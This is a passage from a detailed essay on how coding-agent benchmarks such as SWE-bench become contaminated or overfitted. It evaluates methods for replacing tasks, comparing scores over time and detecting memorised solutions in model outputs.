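Agent suites are too small to benefit from this guarantee. For 200 submissions, a budget of 10 and an error of 5 points, the formula gives about 6,700 tasks, while SWE-bench Pro's held-out set has 858. The procedure could still reduce overfitting in practice, but it needs public and private tasks of the same kind. The held-out set would therefore suit it much better than the commercial set, where scores differ from the public ones for reasons other than overfitting, and those differences would quickly use up the budget.

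*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competitions. The leaderboard shows a team's best score so far and updates it only if a new submission beats it by a fixed step, rounding the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. If a submission falls short, the team learns only that it did. This prevents a team from slowly raising its score by keeping every change that gains half a point.

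They guarantee that the displayed score will probably be within about (ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3) of the true rate of the best submission so far, again ignoring constants. With 200 submissions, this margin is 11 points for a test of 10,000 items and 46 points for a test of 100, which is too wide to be useful as a guarantee.

The Ladder also does little to prevent lucky scores. In the example with 200 equally able agents and 100 tasks, a leaderboard with a step of 10 points would most likely end up showing 60%. The first agent would probably score close to 50%, and another would eventually beat it by more than 10 points. The evaluator would still have to retest the winner on unused tasks.

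### Did reuse do as much harm as people feared?

Machine learning researchers have reused some test sets for years without any such protection, and the damage seems to have been small. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the originals, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

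Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy was lower on the new images probably because they were slightly harder, not because the models had overfitted to the old ones. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, newer models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

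*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public leaderboard scores with final scores on hidden data in 120 Kaggle competitions and similarly found little sign of substantial overfitting in most of them.

This is good evidence that the worst case is rare, since few researchers set out to extract a test set from its scores. It is less reassuring for small agent suites, because the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so luck could have inflated scores only slightly however heavily researchers reused it. If 10,000 equally able models were each right half the time, the luckiest would score only about 0.9 points too high on ImageNet, compared with 19 points on a suite of 100 tasks.

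The same experiment is a reason for caution about the gaps on SWE-bench Pro. When Recht and colleagues collected new images in nearly the same way as the old ones, scores fell by 11 to 14 points, with no sign of overfitting to the old ones. Scale's commercial tasks differ from its public tasks far more than the two sets of images did, and three of the four gaps are smaller than that drop.

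## Replacing tasks with new or altered ones

Once a suite has leaked, or developers have tuned their agents to it for too long, the evaluator can replace its tasks. She can collect problems that arose after the model's training cutoff, pay people to write new ones, or alter the tasks she already has.

### Collecting recent tasks

No model can have trained on a repair that a programmer wrote after the model came out. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a pipeline that collects repairs from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, and records their dates. It works in four steps:

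1. Download about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) that go with bug reports, from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories.
2. Keep those that maintainers accepted, that resolve a single report, change 1 to 15 files, and add or change tests. About 153,400 remain.
3. Have a language model read each project's setup files and write instructions for installing it. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
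4. Run the tests before and after the human fix, and keep the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and all of them pass after it.

This produced 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original pull requests. The first benchmark used 294 of them.

Building such suites automatically mainly takes computing time and is far faster than building them by hand. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions one team that spent over 200 hours setting up environments and another that needed 68 annotators and about a year to make 1,632 tasks. The paper's own suite, SWE-bench-Live, has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and an agent installs each project. Old code often breaks when the installer fetches the latest versions of the packages the code depends on, so the installer is limited to versions that existed on the task's date.

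Automation is worse at judging whether a task is fair. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to do this and tested it on 413 examples that people had rated. The model was right 79% of the time about whether the bug report was clear enough, but always giving the more common label would have scored 80%. It was right 67% of the time about whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. Some unsolvable tasks will therefore stay in the suite.

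Using recent tasks prevents contamination only for models that are older than the tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues flag a result as potentially contaminated if it includes tasks from before the model's release. The first version of SWE-bench-Live covers January 2024 to April 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, on the full set, so most of the tasks were older than the model. New tasks can also soon become training data. Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 tasks from the SWE-rebench leaderboard with ready-made environments, which developers can use to train their next models.

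### Do models do worse on recent tasks?

Both teams ran the same models on SWE-bench Verified and on their own tasks. The percentages for SWE-rebench's March–April 2025 set imply that it had 105 tasks. The 95% margins of error below are calculated from the number of tasks in each set. They are somewhat too wide for SWE-rebench because each of its scores is an average of five runs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Newer tasks | Fall in points |
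|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% (SWE-bench-Live, 1,319 tasks) | 24 ± 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% (SWE-rebench, 105 tasks) | 18 ± 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% (SWE-rebench) | 13 ± 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% (SWE-rebench) | 7 ± 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% (SWE-rebench) | 4 ± 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% (SWE-rebench) | 2 ± 6 |

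Stronger models also score lower on recent tasks. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* (2026), the leading models all score around 80% on SWE-bench Verified. In AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, Claude Opus 4.6 came first on 57 tasks from the February 2026 update with 65.3%, and the margin of error is about 12 points either way. AI Productivity also finds the wider spread between models on the new tasks revealing, but the spread it reports is nearly six points, a difference of only three or four tasks.

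Harder tasks could explain much of the fall in scores. People checked every task in SWE-bench Verified for clarity and fair tests, but nobody did this for the newer suites. Scores also depend heavily on the size of the fix. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 48% of tasks whose human fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or over 100 lines. Suppose small fixes make up 60% of an old suite and 30% of a new one, and an agent completes 48% of the tasks with small fixes and 10% of the rest. Its score would drop from 33% to 21% without any contamination.

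Two other results from Zhang and colleagues help narrow down the cause of the fall. Claude completed 23% of the 216 tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, still 20 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified, so unfamiliar projects can't be the main reason. Its success rate was also roughly the same for bug reports from early 2024 as for those from early 2025. If merely having a public fix in the training data helped a lot, Claude should have done better on the older ones, unless they happened to be harder. The remaining possible explanations are heavier exposure to SWE-bench itself, tuning to it, and SWE-bench's tasks being easier.

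Comparing two versions of one model partly controls for difficulty, because both versions attempt the same tasks. DeepSeek's March version beat its December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the recent tasks, as would happen with contamination or tuning. However, the March version led by 2.6 points on SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks, so the evidence is weak. A capable model that predates both suites would be a better control, but the fixes in SWE-bench were public years before such models existed.

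### Writing tasks from scratch

Datacurve, a training-data company, made DeepSWE, a suite of 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Shi (2026) explains in *DeepSWE* that engineers write the tasks in competition for bounties, and that many of them maintain or regularly contribute to the projects involved. For the calendar library, a maintainer might invent a feature that nobody has built, such as merging two people's calendars, and write a working version with tests. The tests check what the program does, so an agent can pass even if its function names differ from the maintainer's. Epoch AI notes that the engineers never submit their solutions to the projects, so the solutions stay out of the projects' public code.

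This takes scarce expert time, which is probably why DeepSWE has only 113 tasks while the SWE-rebench pipeline produced over 21,000. Scores on the new tasks are also hard to compare with scores on older suites. Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, so a model may score lower on DeepSWE because its tasks are harder.

The tasks were unpublished until Datacurve released *DeepSWE*. Anyone can now download the package, which includes the tests and reference solutions, so later models can train on them. A project might also add one of the invented features, which would put a similar solution into the public code. And because Datacurve builds training data for coding, a model could benefit from practising on the company's other tasks, even if it never saw these 113 tasks.

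### Altering existing tasks

An evaluator can make new versions of the calendar task in at least three ways. She can rename `recurrence.py` and its functions. She can restructure the library, for example by splitting the faulty calculation across two files. She can also change what the program should do, so that a meeting follows the attendee's time zone instead of the organiser's.

After each change, the task writer runs the tests on the faulty code, where they should fail, and on a matching version of the reference solution, where they should pass. If she has changed the required behaviour, she should also run the tests on the original repair, updated with the new names. If they pass, an agent that remembers the original repair can still use it.

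Renaming takes almost no effort because software can do it. Changing the behaviour requires a new solution and new tests, so it can take nearly as much work as writing a task from scratch. Language models can do some of this work, but people still have to check it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions from textbooks, working out the steps of the solution before the question. Experts spent about 24 minutes checking each question in a sample. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, they found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance ones. An agent task would probably take longer to check, since the expert also has to examine an environment and a grader.

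The easiest changes remove the least leakage. Renaming prevents word-for-word recall, but an agent can still remember that the calculation should use local time. Singh's models likewise still benefited from exposure after he renamed the tables and fields. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may have trained their models on the altered formats too. If the evaluator publishes the program that makes the variants, a developer can generate thousands of them for practice.

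### New tasks that follow an old pattern

Training on similar tasks can raise a model's score even on a task that nobody has seen, which is the distributional type of contamination. This could easily happen with SWE-rebench, because Badertdinov and colleagues use one pipeline to collect both the 21,336 tasks they publish as suitable for reinforcement learning and the newer tasks they use to evaluate models.

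The pipeline's filters make all these tasks alike. Every bug report led to a repair that maintainers accepted, and every repair came with tests and touched no more than 15 files. An agent trained on thousands of these tasks can learn that bug reports are always justified and that a fairly contained change will satisfy the tests. In ordinary maintenance, some bug reports come from users who have misread the manual, and the right response is to leave the code alone.

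Comparing old and new tasks can't detect this. If practice adds 15 points on anything the pipeline produces and 3 points on ordinary maintenance work, the agent's scores on last year's tasks and this month's will both rise by 15. The gap between them won't change, and the evaluator may conclude that the whole improvement is real. To check, she needs tasks that don't follow the pipeline's usual pattern, such as complaints with no bug behind them or faults that only appear when two programs run together.

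### Comparing models tested in different months

Replacing tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. The January figures below come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* and imply a set of 48 tasks. The February figures come from AI-Radar.

| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% |
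| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |

An evaluator who had tested Opus only in January and GLM-5 only in February would have seen GLM-5 score 10 points higher, although Opus beat it in both months. The February tasks may have been easier, but according to AI Productivity, the organisers also replaced the 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text.

The published standard errors, about 1 point for each model in January, measure only how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks. They leave out the chance involved in which tasks entered the set, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points with only 48 tasks. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, with 110 new tasks for March to May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. This cuts the margin to about 9 points, but a larger batch takes longer to collect, so more models will have come out after its oldest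 tasks.

The evaluator could rerun every old model on each new set, but this is expensive and companies eventually withdraw old models. It is cheaper to include some of the same tasks, called anchors, every month. Suppose that in January, model A completes 60% of 40 anchors and 50% of the new tasks. In February, model B completes 60% of the same anchors and 62% of that month's new tasks. The equal anchor scores suggest that the two models are equally able and that February's new tasks were easier.

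If the anchor scores differ, she can use a Rasch model, which estimates the chance of success from an agent's ability *θ* and a task's difficulty *d*:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *d*))

Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page fits a model of this kind to 36,289 results from 68 systems on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The natural logarithm of a system's odds of success on a task equals the system's ability *θ* minus the task's difficulty *d*, so the difference between two systems' log-odds on the same task is the difference in their ability.

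Now suppose the 40 anchors have leaked and model B completes 70% of them, although its true ability hasn't changed. The log-odds are 0.41 for 60% and 0.85 for 70%, so B appears to be 0.44 more able than A. Model A's 50% on the January tasks corresponds to log-odds of zero. Adding 0.44 gives B a predicted score of 61% on those tasks, which it was never given. The correct figure is 50%, so the leak has produced a false lead of 11 points.

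The anchors are the tasks most likely to leak, because she sends them to every company every month. She can reduce this risk by retiring a few at a time, after their replacements have run alongside them for a month or two. Using more anchors would make the score more precise, since a score on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, but it would also give her more old tasks to protect.

### Benchmarks that a model can take but not learn from

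Al-Lawati and colleagues object to rotation because it takes a lot of work and makes progress hard to track. In May 2026, they proposed publishing a benchmark once, in a form that a model can answer but that is useless for training. Recovering the original questions from this form should be impractical, a model should give about the same answers as it would to the plain text, and the benchmark should be convertible for other models.

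Their mechanism uses the KV cache of a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers used to produce later tokens. Software stores them in the cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The evaluator would run each question through a widely used model and publish the cache, another set of internal numbers for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. A model can generate a reply from the cache and the last token's numbers, but standard training needs the words of the question.

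Other models represent text with different numbers, so their developers would have to translate the cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest calculating the translation from the two models' weights or, later, from a few hundred public examples that both models have processed. They support this with earlier research on combining parts of different models. It remains to be shown that a whole benchmark gives the same scores after translation, especially when answers are long.

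The protection also has gaps. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from a cache, although this works less well on many newer models. More simply, an attacker could add an instruction to repeat the question and let the model continue. A developer could also write software that trains the model to produce the published answer while keeping the cache fixed. The scheme should still prevent much accidental contamination, because a crawler that picked up the files would collect only numbers and unexplained answers.

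The method is a poor fit for agent tasks. Al-Lawati and colleagues themselves say it is less compatible with benchmarks where an agent's actions change what it sees next, and suggest that it may suit only parts of them. In the calendar task, the evaluator could publish the complaint as a cache, but the library and the tests have to be ordinary code or they won't run. When the agent opens `recurrence.py`, it receives plain text, and the evaluator can't prepare a cache for this in advance because she doesn't know which files the agent will open or in what order.

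Publishing the answer in plain text is also much riskier for agent tasks. A multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, which is useless without the question, but the nine-line repair identifies the file and shows what was wrong with it. The scheme would therefore hide the complaint and expose the repair, which helps an agent most. The evaluator could withhold the repair and tests and run the environment on her own server, but that would already be a private evaluation.

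## Signs of memorised tasks in a model's answers

Evaluators who keep using a public suite have to judge whether a model remembers the tasks. They usually can't see its training data, so they can only examine what the model writes in answer to direct questions and in the patches it submits.

Most signs of memorisation could have another explanation. A model may name `recurrence.py` as soon as it reads a bug report about weekly meetings because it memorised the task, or because its training data covered the calendar library. It may reproduce the maintainer's nine-line fix because it memorised the fix, or because there is only one sensible way to fix the bug. The strongest evidence is an arbitrary detail that a solver couldn't work out, such as an odd variable name or the wording of a comment.

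### Asking a model to recite the task

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. An early clue of contamination appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a task from the web framework Django. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. The name almost certainly came from the model's training data, though not necessarily from the benchmark, because Django's release notes also describe the change.

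OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the suite: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questions the target model for up to 15 turns and adapts its approach to the replies. It can also write the opening words of the target's answer, which probably makes a refusal less likely.
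3. After each turn, a judge model assesses how much new detail the target has revealed and grades the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checks that GPT-5 hasn't given too much away.
5. People review the strong examples before OpenAI publishes them.

The fourth step matters because GPT-5 has the answer and could hint at it during any of 15 turns. According to OpenAI, all three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model, and the examples differ a lot in strength as evidence.

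Gemini gave the strongest sign of having memorised a task. GPT-5 gave it only the identifier, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the task and the patch. Gemini described the bug, which let usernames end with a line break, and reproduced both changed lines with the right line numbers. Those details can't be worked out from the identifier, so Gemini had seen the fix before. It may have learned the fix from Django's public history and not from a copy of the benchmark, because the number in the identifier is also the number of the pull request on GitHub.

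GPT-5 gave Claude the identifier of a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers, and mentioned that the fix stops an automatic conversion of certain arrays. Claude named the right file and function, then quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The fix deletes those four lines, although OpenAI describes them as the change that the fix introduced. They were already in the public library, and an agent doing the task would find them in its environment. Claude had clearly memorised part of Astropy and could tell which part was relevant. The example doesn't show that Claude knew the fix, because GPT-5 had already described it in the question.

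GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence from a bug report about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It proposed returning early if either the username or the password is missing, and its two new lines match the gold patch. However, it put them at the top of the function, while the maintainers put them after a step that can fill in a missing username, so GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid logins. A good Django programmer might also have guessed the change from the hint. The example is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than OpenAI's description of it as the exact gold patch implies.

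OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model reproduced. The examples are good evidence that some solutions leaked, but they can't show how much the leaks raised any score.

The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model recited a complete gold patch. This suggests that SWE-bench Pro is less contaminated, but longer patches could also explain the difference. Gemini had to recall two changed lines, whereas reference solutions in SWE-bench Pro average more than 100 lines, so a model could have seen both suites equally often and still recite only the shorter answers. A better control would be to question the models about short fixes made after their training cutoffs. Any strong cases there would have to come from good guesses or from hints by GPT-5.

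As with canary strings, reciting a task is evidence that the model memorised it, but failing to recite it doesn't rule memorisation out. The model may still reproduce the fix from memory once it is given the surrounding code.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports success rates for a whole suite. Models were given only a repository's name and a bug report, then asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it matched any file in the gold patch. In SWE-bench Verified, the repository for an average task contains about 760 Python files, so random guesses would almost always be wrong.

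OpenAI's o3 had the best result on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%, while the best result on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench was 53%. The outside tasks included 245 from seven popular Python projects, such as pandas and PyTorch, whose code most models have probably also seen. With samples of this size, the 23-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

The 76% accuracy is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. An engineer who had worked on Django for years could name many of the files too, and nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. Bug reports can also contain file paths, for example in error messages, so Liang and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for reports without paths or import statements. The gap between the 76% and the accuracy on other projects is better evidence, but it could partly reflect differences in how predictable the projects'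 file names are or how many files they have.

Comparing old and new bug reports from the same project would better separate memory of a task from knowledge of the project. Knowing how Django is organised helps with both old and new reports, whereas remembering a task helps only with the old ones. Liang and colleagues collected 217 mostly recent reports from SWE-bench's repositories to make this comparison. An evaluator can also give the model a list of the project's files to reduce the advantage of knowing the layout. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two Claude models such a list in a similar test, described in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*

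In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix changes and asked models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token runs in each answer also appeared in the real code. The share reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks but no more than 18% on other suites. Here too, a model could show high overlap because it had read the library many times, even if it had never seen the benchmark. That difference doesn't matter for claims about how well a model handles private code, because either kind of familiarity inflates the benchmark score.

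### Solving the same task in separate sessions

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, starts from the idea that a model will write a memorised solution the same way every time but will vary when it has to work one out. A model solves each task five times in separate sessions, at temperature zero and with only the bug report. Its answers can still vary at that temperature because of small differences in how the servers process each request. The contamination score is

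score = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *s*)

where *g* is the patches' average similarity to the gold patch, *d* is how much they differ from one another, and *s* is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contaminated.

Song tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The two Django tasks that GPT-5.2 and Gemini had partly or fully reproduced for OpenAI scored 1.00 and 0.96. Claude submitted the same patch in all five sessions, in under six seconds on average and without any analysis first. The Astropy task scored 0.51, with five different solutions, so Song reclassified it as genuine reasoning. This is consistent with Claude Opus 4.5 having quoted only the old code, but it can't establish whether Opus 4.5 remembered the fix, because Song tested Opus 4.6.

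The high scores could also be due to the fixes being so short. Both Django fixes change or add just two lines, and five good programmers might well write them identically, especially if the bug report suggests the solution. A two-line patch is also quick to write and needs little analysis, so the speed and the missing reasoning are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem.

The formula also readily counts consistency as contamination. A model that submits the same patch five times scores 0.5 for consistency alone, so a similarity of 0.2 to the gold patch is enough to reach the threshold. Claude's patches for the three control tasks had average similarities of 0.21 to 0.41, so all three tasks would have counted as contaminated if Claude had been perfectly consistent.

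Another Astropy task was flagged this way. Claude's five patches were almost identical to one another but had a similarity of only 0.28 to the gold patch, which gave a score of 0.64. Song thinks Claude had memorised some other solution, perhaps from an online discussion. Alternatively, Claude could have made the same mistake five times.

Song reports that the scores separate contaminated tasks from clean ones perfectly, with a *p*-value of about 0.012. But Song relabelled two tasks after seeing how Claude behaved on them, and with the original labels the same test gives about 0.048. Nine tasks and one model are too few to validate the method. Running it on small, obvious fixes from after the model's cutoff would help show how often a model writes the same patch five times without remembering it.

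The method can also miss contamination. If a model has memorised only that the calendar calculation should use local time, it could write five different patches based on that leaked detail.

### Comparing finished patches with the reference solution

A memorisation screen can use the patches that agents have already submitted, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the model again. *SWE Atlas* applied a simple one to its refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. For each successful patch, it compared the added lines with those in the gold patch and calculated

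Jaccard similarity = number of lines in both patches / number of lines in at least one of them

The average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. *SWE Atlas* takes this to mean that the models' patches share between a third and half of their added lines with the gold patch, but the real shares are higher. Two patches of 100 lines with 68 lines in common contain 132 distinct lines in total, so their similarity is 68/132, or 0.52. For patches of equal length, a similarity of 0.51 means they share about two thirds of their lines, and 0.35 means about half.

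Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Refactoring often moves existing code to another file, and the moved lines then count as added in both patches.

An average is also a poor way to detect memorised solutions, since a model could reproduce a few from memory and work out the rest. If 10% of its patches were exact copies and the rest had an average similarity of 0.28, the overall average would be 0.35, the same as GPT-5.4's. Counting the patches with a similarity near 1 would be more useful. *SWE Atlas* describes its distribution of similarity scores as inconsistent with word-for-word memorisation but gives only the averages. It acknowledges that the check doesn't prove the tasks are uncontaminated.

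Counting matching lines can't distinguish an unusual choice from an obvious one. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead used a version of Claude as an auditor to compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation, from 0 to 1. The evidence includes distinctive comments and copied code that could have been written differently. Anthropic instructs the auditor to discount overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway. A separate rule flags patches that copy a lot of comment text.

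Anthropic screened every attempt by every model in the comparison and flagged a task if any attempt looked memorised. It removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three suites at its reference threshold of 0.7. With those tasks removed, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

| Suite | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
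| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |

Even on the multilingual suite, the lead would be at least 6 points. Mythos Preview also stayed well ahead at other thresholds, until so few tasks remained that the scores became unstable. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

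For word-for-word recall, that seems right. The screen is much less informative about partial recall, which may leave no trace in the patch. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder flagged tasks. As Anthropic loosened the filter and put flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same while the older models' scores fell. Anthropic also cites similar gains on private tasks that aren't in any training data. Those gains would be better evidence than the screen, but outsiders can't check them.

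The share of tasks removed can overstate the share the models memorised, because a single false alarm can remove a task. Suppose three models each make five attempts at a task, and the auditor wrongly flags 1% of patches that weren't memorised. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. Errors on the same task are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but false alarms could still account for many of the removed tasks.

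Recall doesn't always raise a score, either. In one transcript that Anthropic describes, the model worked out, built and tested a solution, then, at the end, seemed to remember the reference solution's exact helper functions. The auditor would be right to flag that patch, but the model might have passed without remembering them.

### How the threshold changes a reported score

According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic excluded flagged tasks from the headline scores it reported for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. The threshold for flagging a task therefore affects those scores.

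Suppose an evaluator runs two agents on 200 public tasks. Her auditor gives each task a probability of memorisation, based on its most suspicious patch, and she keeps only the tasks at or below her threshold.

| Threshold | Tasks kept | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 200 | 130 passed (65%) | 120 passed (60%) |
| 0.9 | 190 | 120 passed (63%) | 114 passed (60%) |
| 0.7 | 170 | 102 passed (60%) | 101 passed (59%) |
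| 0.5 | 140 | 76 passed (54%) | 82 passed (59%) |
| 0.3 | 100 | 48 passed (48%) | 56 passed (56%) |

She can report any score from 48% to 65% for agent A, and either agent can score higher. At 0.7 their scores are almost equal, and at 0.5 agent B leads by 4 points.

The right threshold depends on why the auditor flagged the tasks. Agent A passed 54 of the 60 tasks above 0.5. If it had memorised their solutions, the lower scores are closer to its real ability. But those tasks may have short fixes that most good programmers would write the same way, in which case the filter removes legitimate successes and leaves agent A with the harder tasks.

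Screening out patches that match the reference solution tends to lower an agent's score even if the agent memorised nothing, because such patches almost always pass.

The evaluator can estimate the size of this effect by running the auditor on comparable tasks created after both models' training cutoffs. If it flags 8% of the new tasks and 12% of the old ones, about two thirds of the flags on the old tasks are probably coincidences. She should choose the threshold before seeing the scores, and publish results for several thresholds, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

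### Checking whether the model could have seen the fix

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, check whether the library was in the model's training data and whether the fix was still in the library at the training cutoff. They do not compare patches, arguing that a model can write the reference solution without having seen it, or remember the idea and write something different. An agent's long series of edits makes the second case more common.

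To check for the library, they collect code patterns that recur in the repository and contain a rare word that is hard to guess from the context. The model sees the code before that word and has to supply it. If it would guess right with probability *P*₀ on an unfamiliar library, the chance of at least *k* correct answers in *n* attempts is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀^*i* (1 − *P*₀)^(*n*−*i*), for *i* from *k* to *n*

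With 40 questions and an 8% chance of guessing each one, a model unfamiliar with the library would get about three right. It would get ten or more right only about once in a thousand tests.

Wu and colleagues check for the fix without using the model, by looking at the repository as it was at the training cutoff. They count the task as contaminated if the maintainer's nine lines are still in `recurrence.py`, or if the code there has changed but still passes the task's tests. They count it as clean if someone has since removed the repair or rewritten it beyond recognition.

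The method was validated on three open models with searchable training data. On SWE-bench Verified, it identified about 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. Methods that rely on a model's probabilities did little better than guessing.

Every closed model analysed appeared to have trained on all the repositories in both SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. For these models, the list of contaminated tasks therefore depends only on the cutoff date and the history of the code. Two models with the same cutoff have the same list, even if one has memorised far more than the other.

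The remaining tasks may still be contaminated. An old copy of the library may contain the fix, although Wu and colleagues found that this affected only about 3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the dataset they could search. They didn't check for bug reports or discussions of the fix. A copy of the benchmark would also contain the gold patch.

They then recalculated scores for agents on the two public leaderboards, using only the remaining tasks. Among the top ten agents on each, the largest relative falls were 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, though the two falls are nearly the same in percentage points.

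| Agent | All tasks | Tasks kept | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 8.3 | 11.8% |
| SWE-agent with Llama 4, Multi-SWE-bench | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) | 8.7 | 55.9% |

Harder tasks explain part of the fall on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that would take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full suite but 14% of the tasks that remain. If the OpenHands agent had kept its original success rate at each difficulty level, it would have scored 67.3% on the remaining tasks, so the change in difficulty accounts for about 3 of the 8.3 points. The other 5 points are only about twice the standard error. They could also reflect differences within each level, since code that someone later rewrote may have been harder to work on.

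On Multi-SWE-bench, the same calculation predicts that Llama 4 would solve about nine of the remaining tasks, and it solved four. That is a large shortfall, but it is the biggest among ten agents and depends on only a few tasks.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that contamination matters more for harder bugs. All of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified lost more than 20% of their success rate on tasks that take one to four hours. The OpenHands agent, for example, passed 6 of 25 such tasks, when its original rate would have given about 8. The ten agents attempted the same tasks and most used related models, so their results are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

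Newer models' scores fell less when Wu and colleagues removed the flagged tasks. The relative fall was 42.5% for the best agent using GPT-4, from 2023, and 5.2% for the best one from 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. A leak does add less to the score of a model that could do most of the tasks anyway, but the same pattern would appear without contamination if the remaining tasks were harder, because a weak model's success rate usually falls by a larger proportion on harder tasks.

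Even if a fix was in the training data, the model may not be able to use it. All of the top ten agents failed 30 tasks whose fixes Wu and colleagues count as seen, and in 16 of these the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place. All ten also solved 61 tasks counted as unseen, although the bug reports for 21 of those suggested the solution.

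## Statistical tests for training on a task suite

Whether a patch looks memorised depends partly on what the reader thinks a good programmer would have written anyway. Statistical tests are meant to avoid that judgement. The tester looks for a result that a model with no exposure to the suite could produce only by chance, and calculates how probable that would be.

### Testing for the published order

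Suppose the evaluator shuffles her 100 tasks before publishing them. The order is then arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should find it no more probable than any other order. A model that did train on it may have learned which task comes after the calendar task. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

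1. Join the tasks into one text in the published order and get the model's log-probability for it, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives each token.
2. Shuffle the tasks and do the same again, *r* times.
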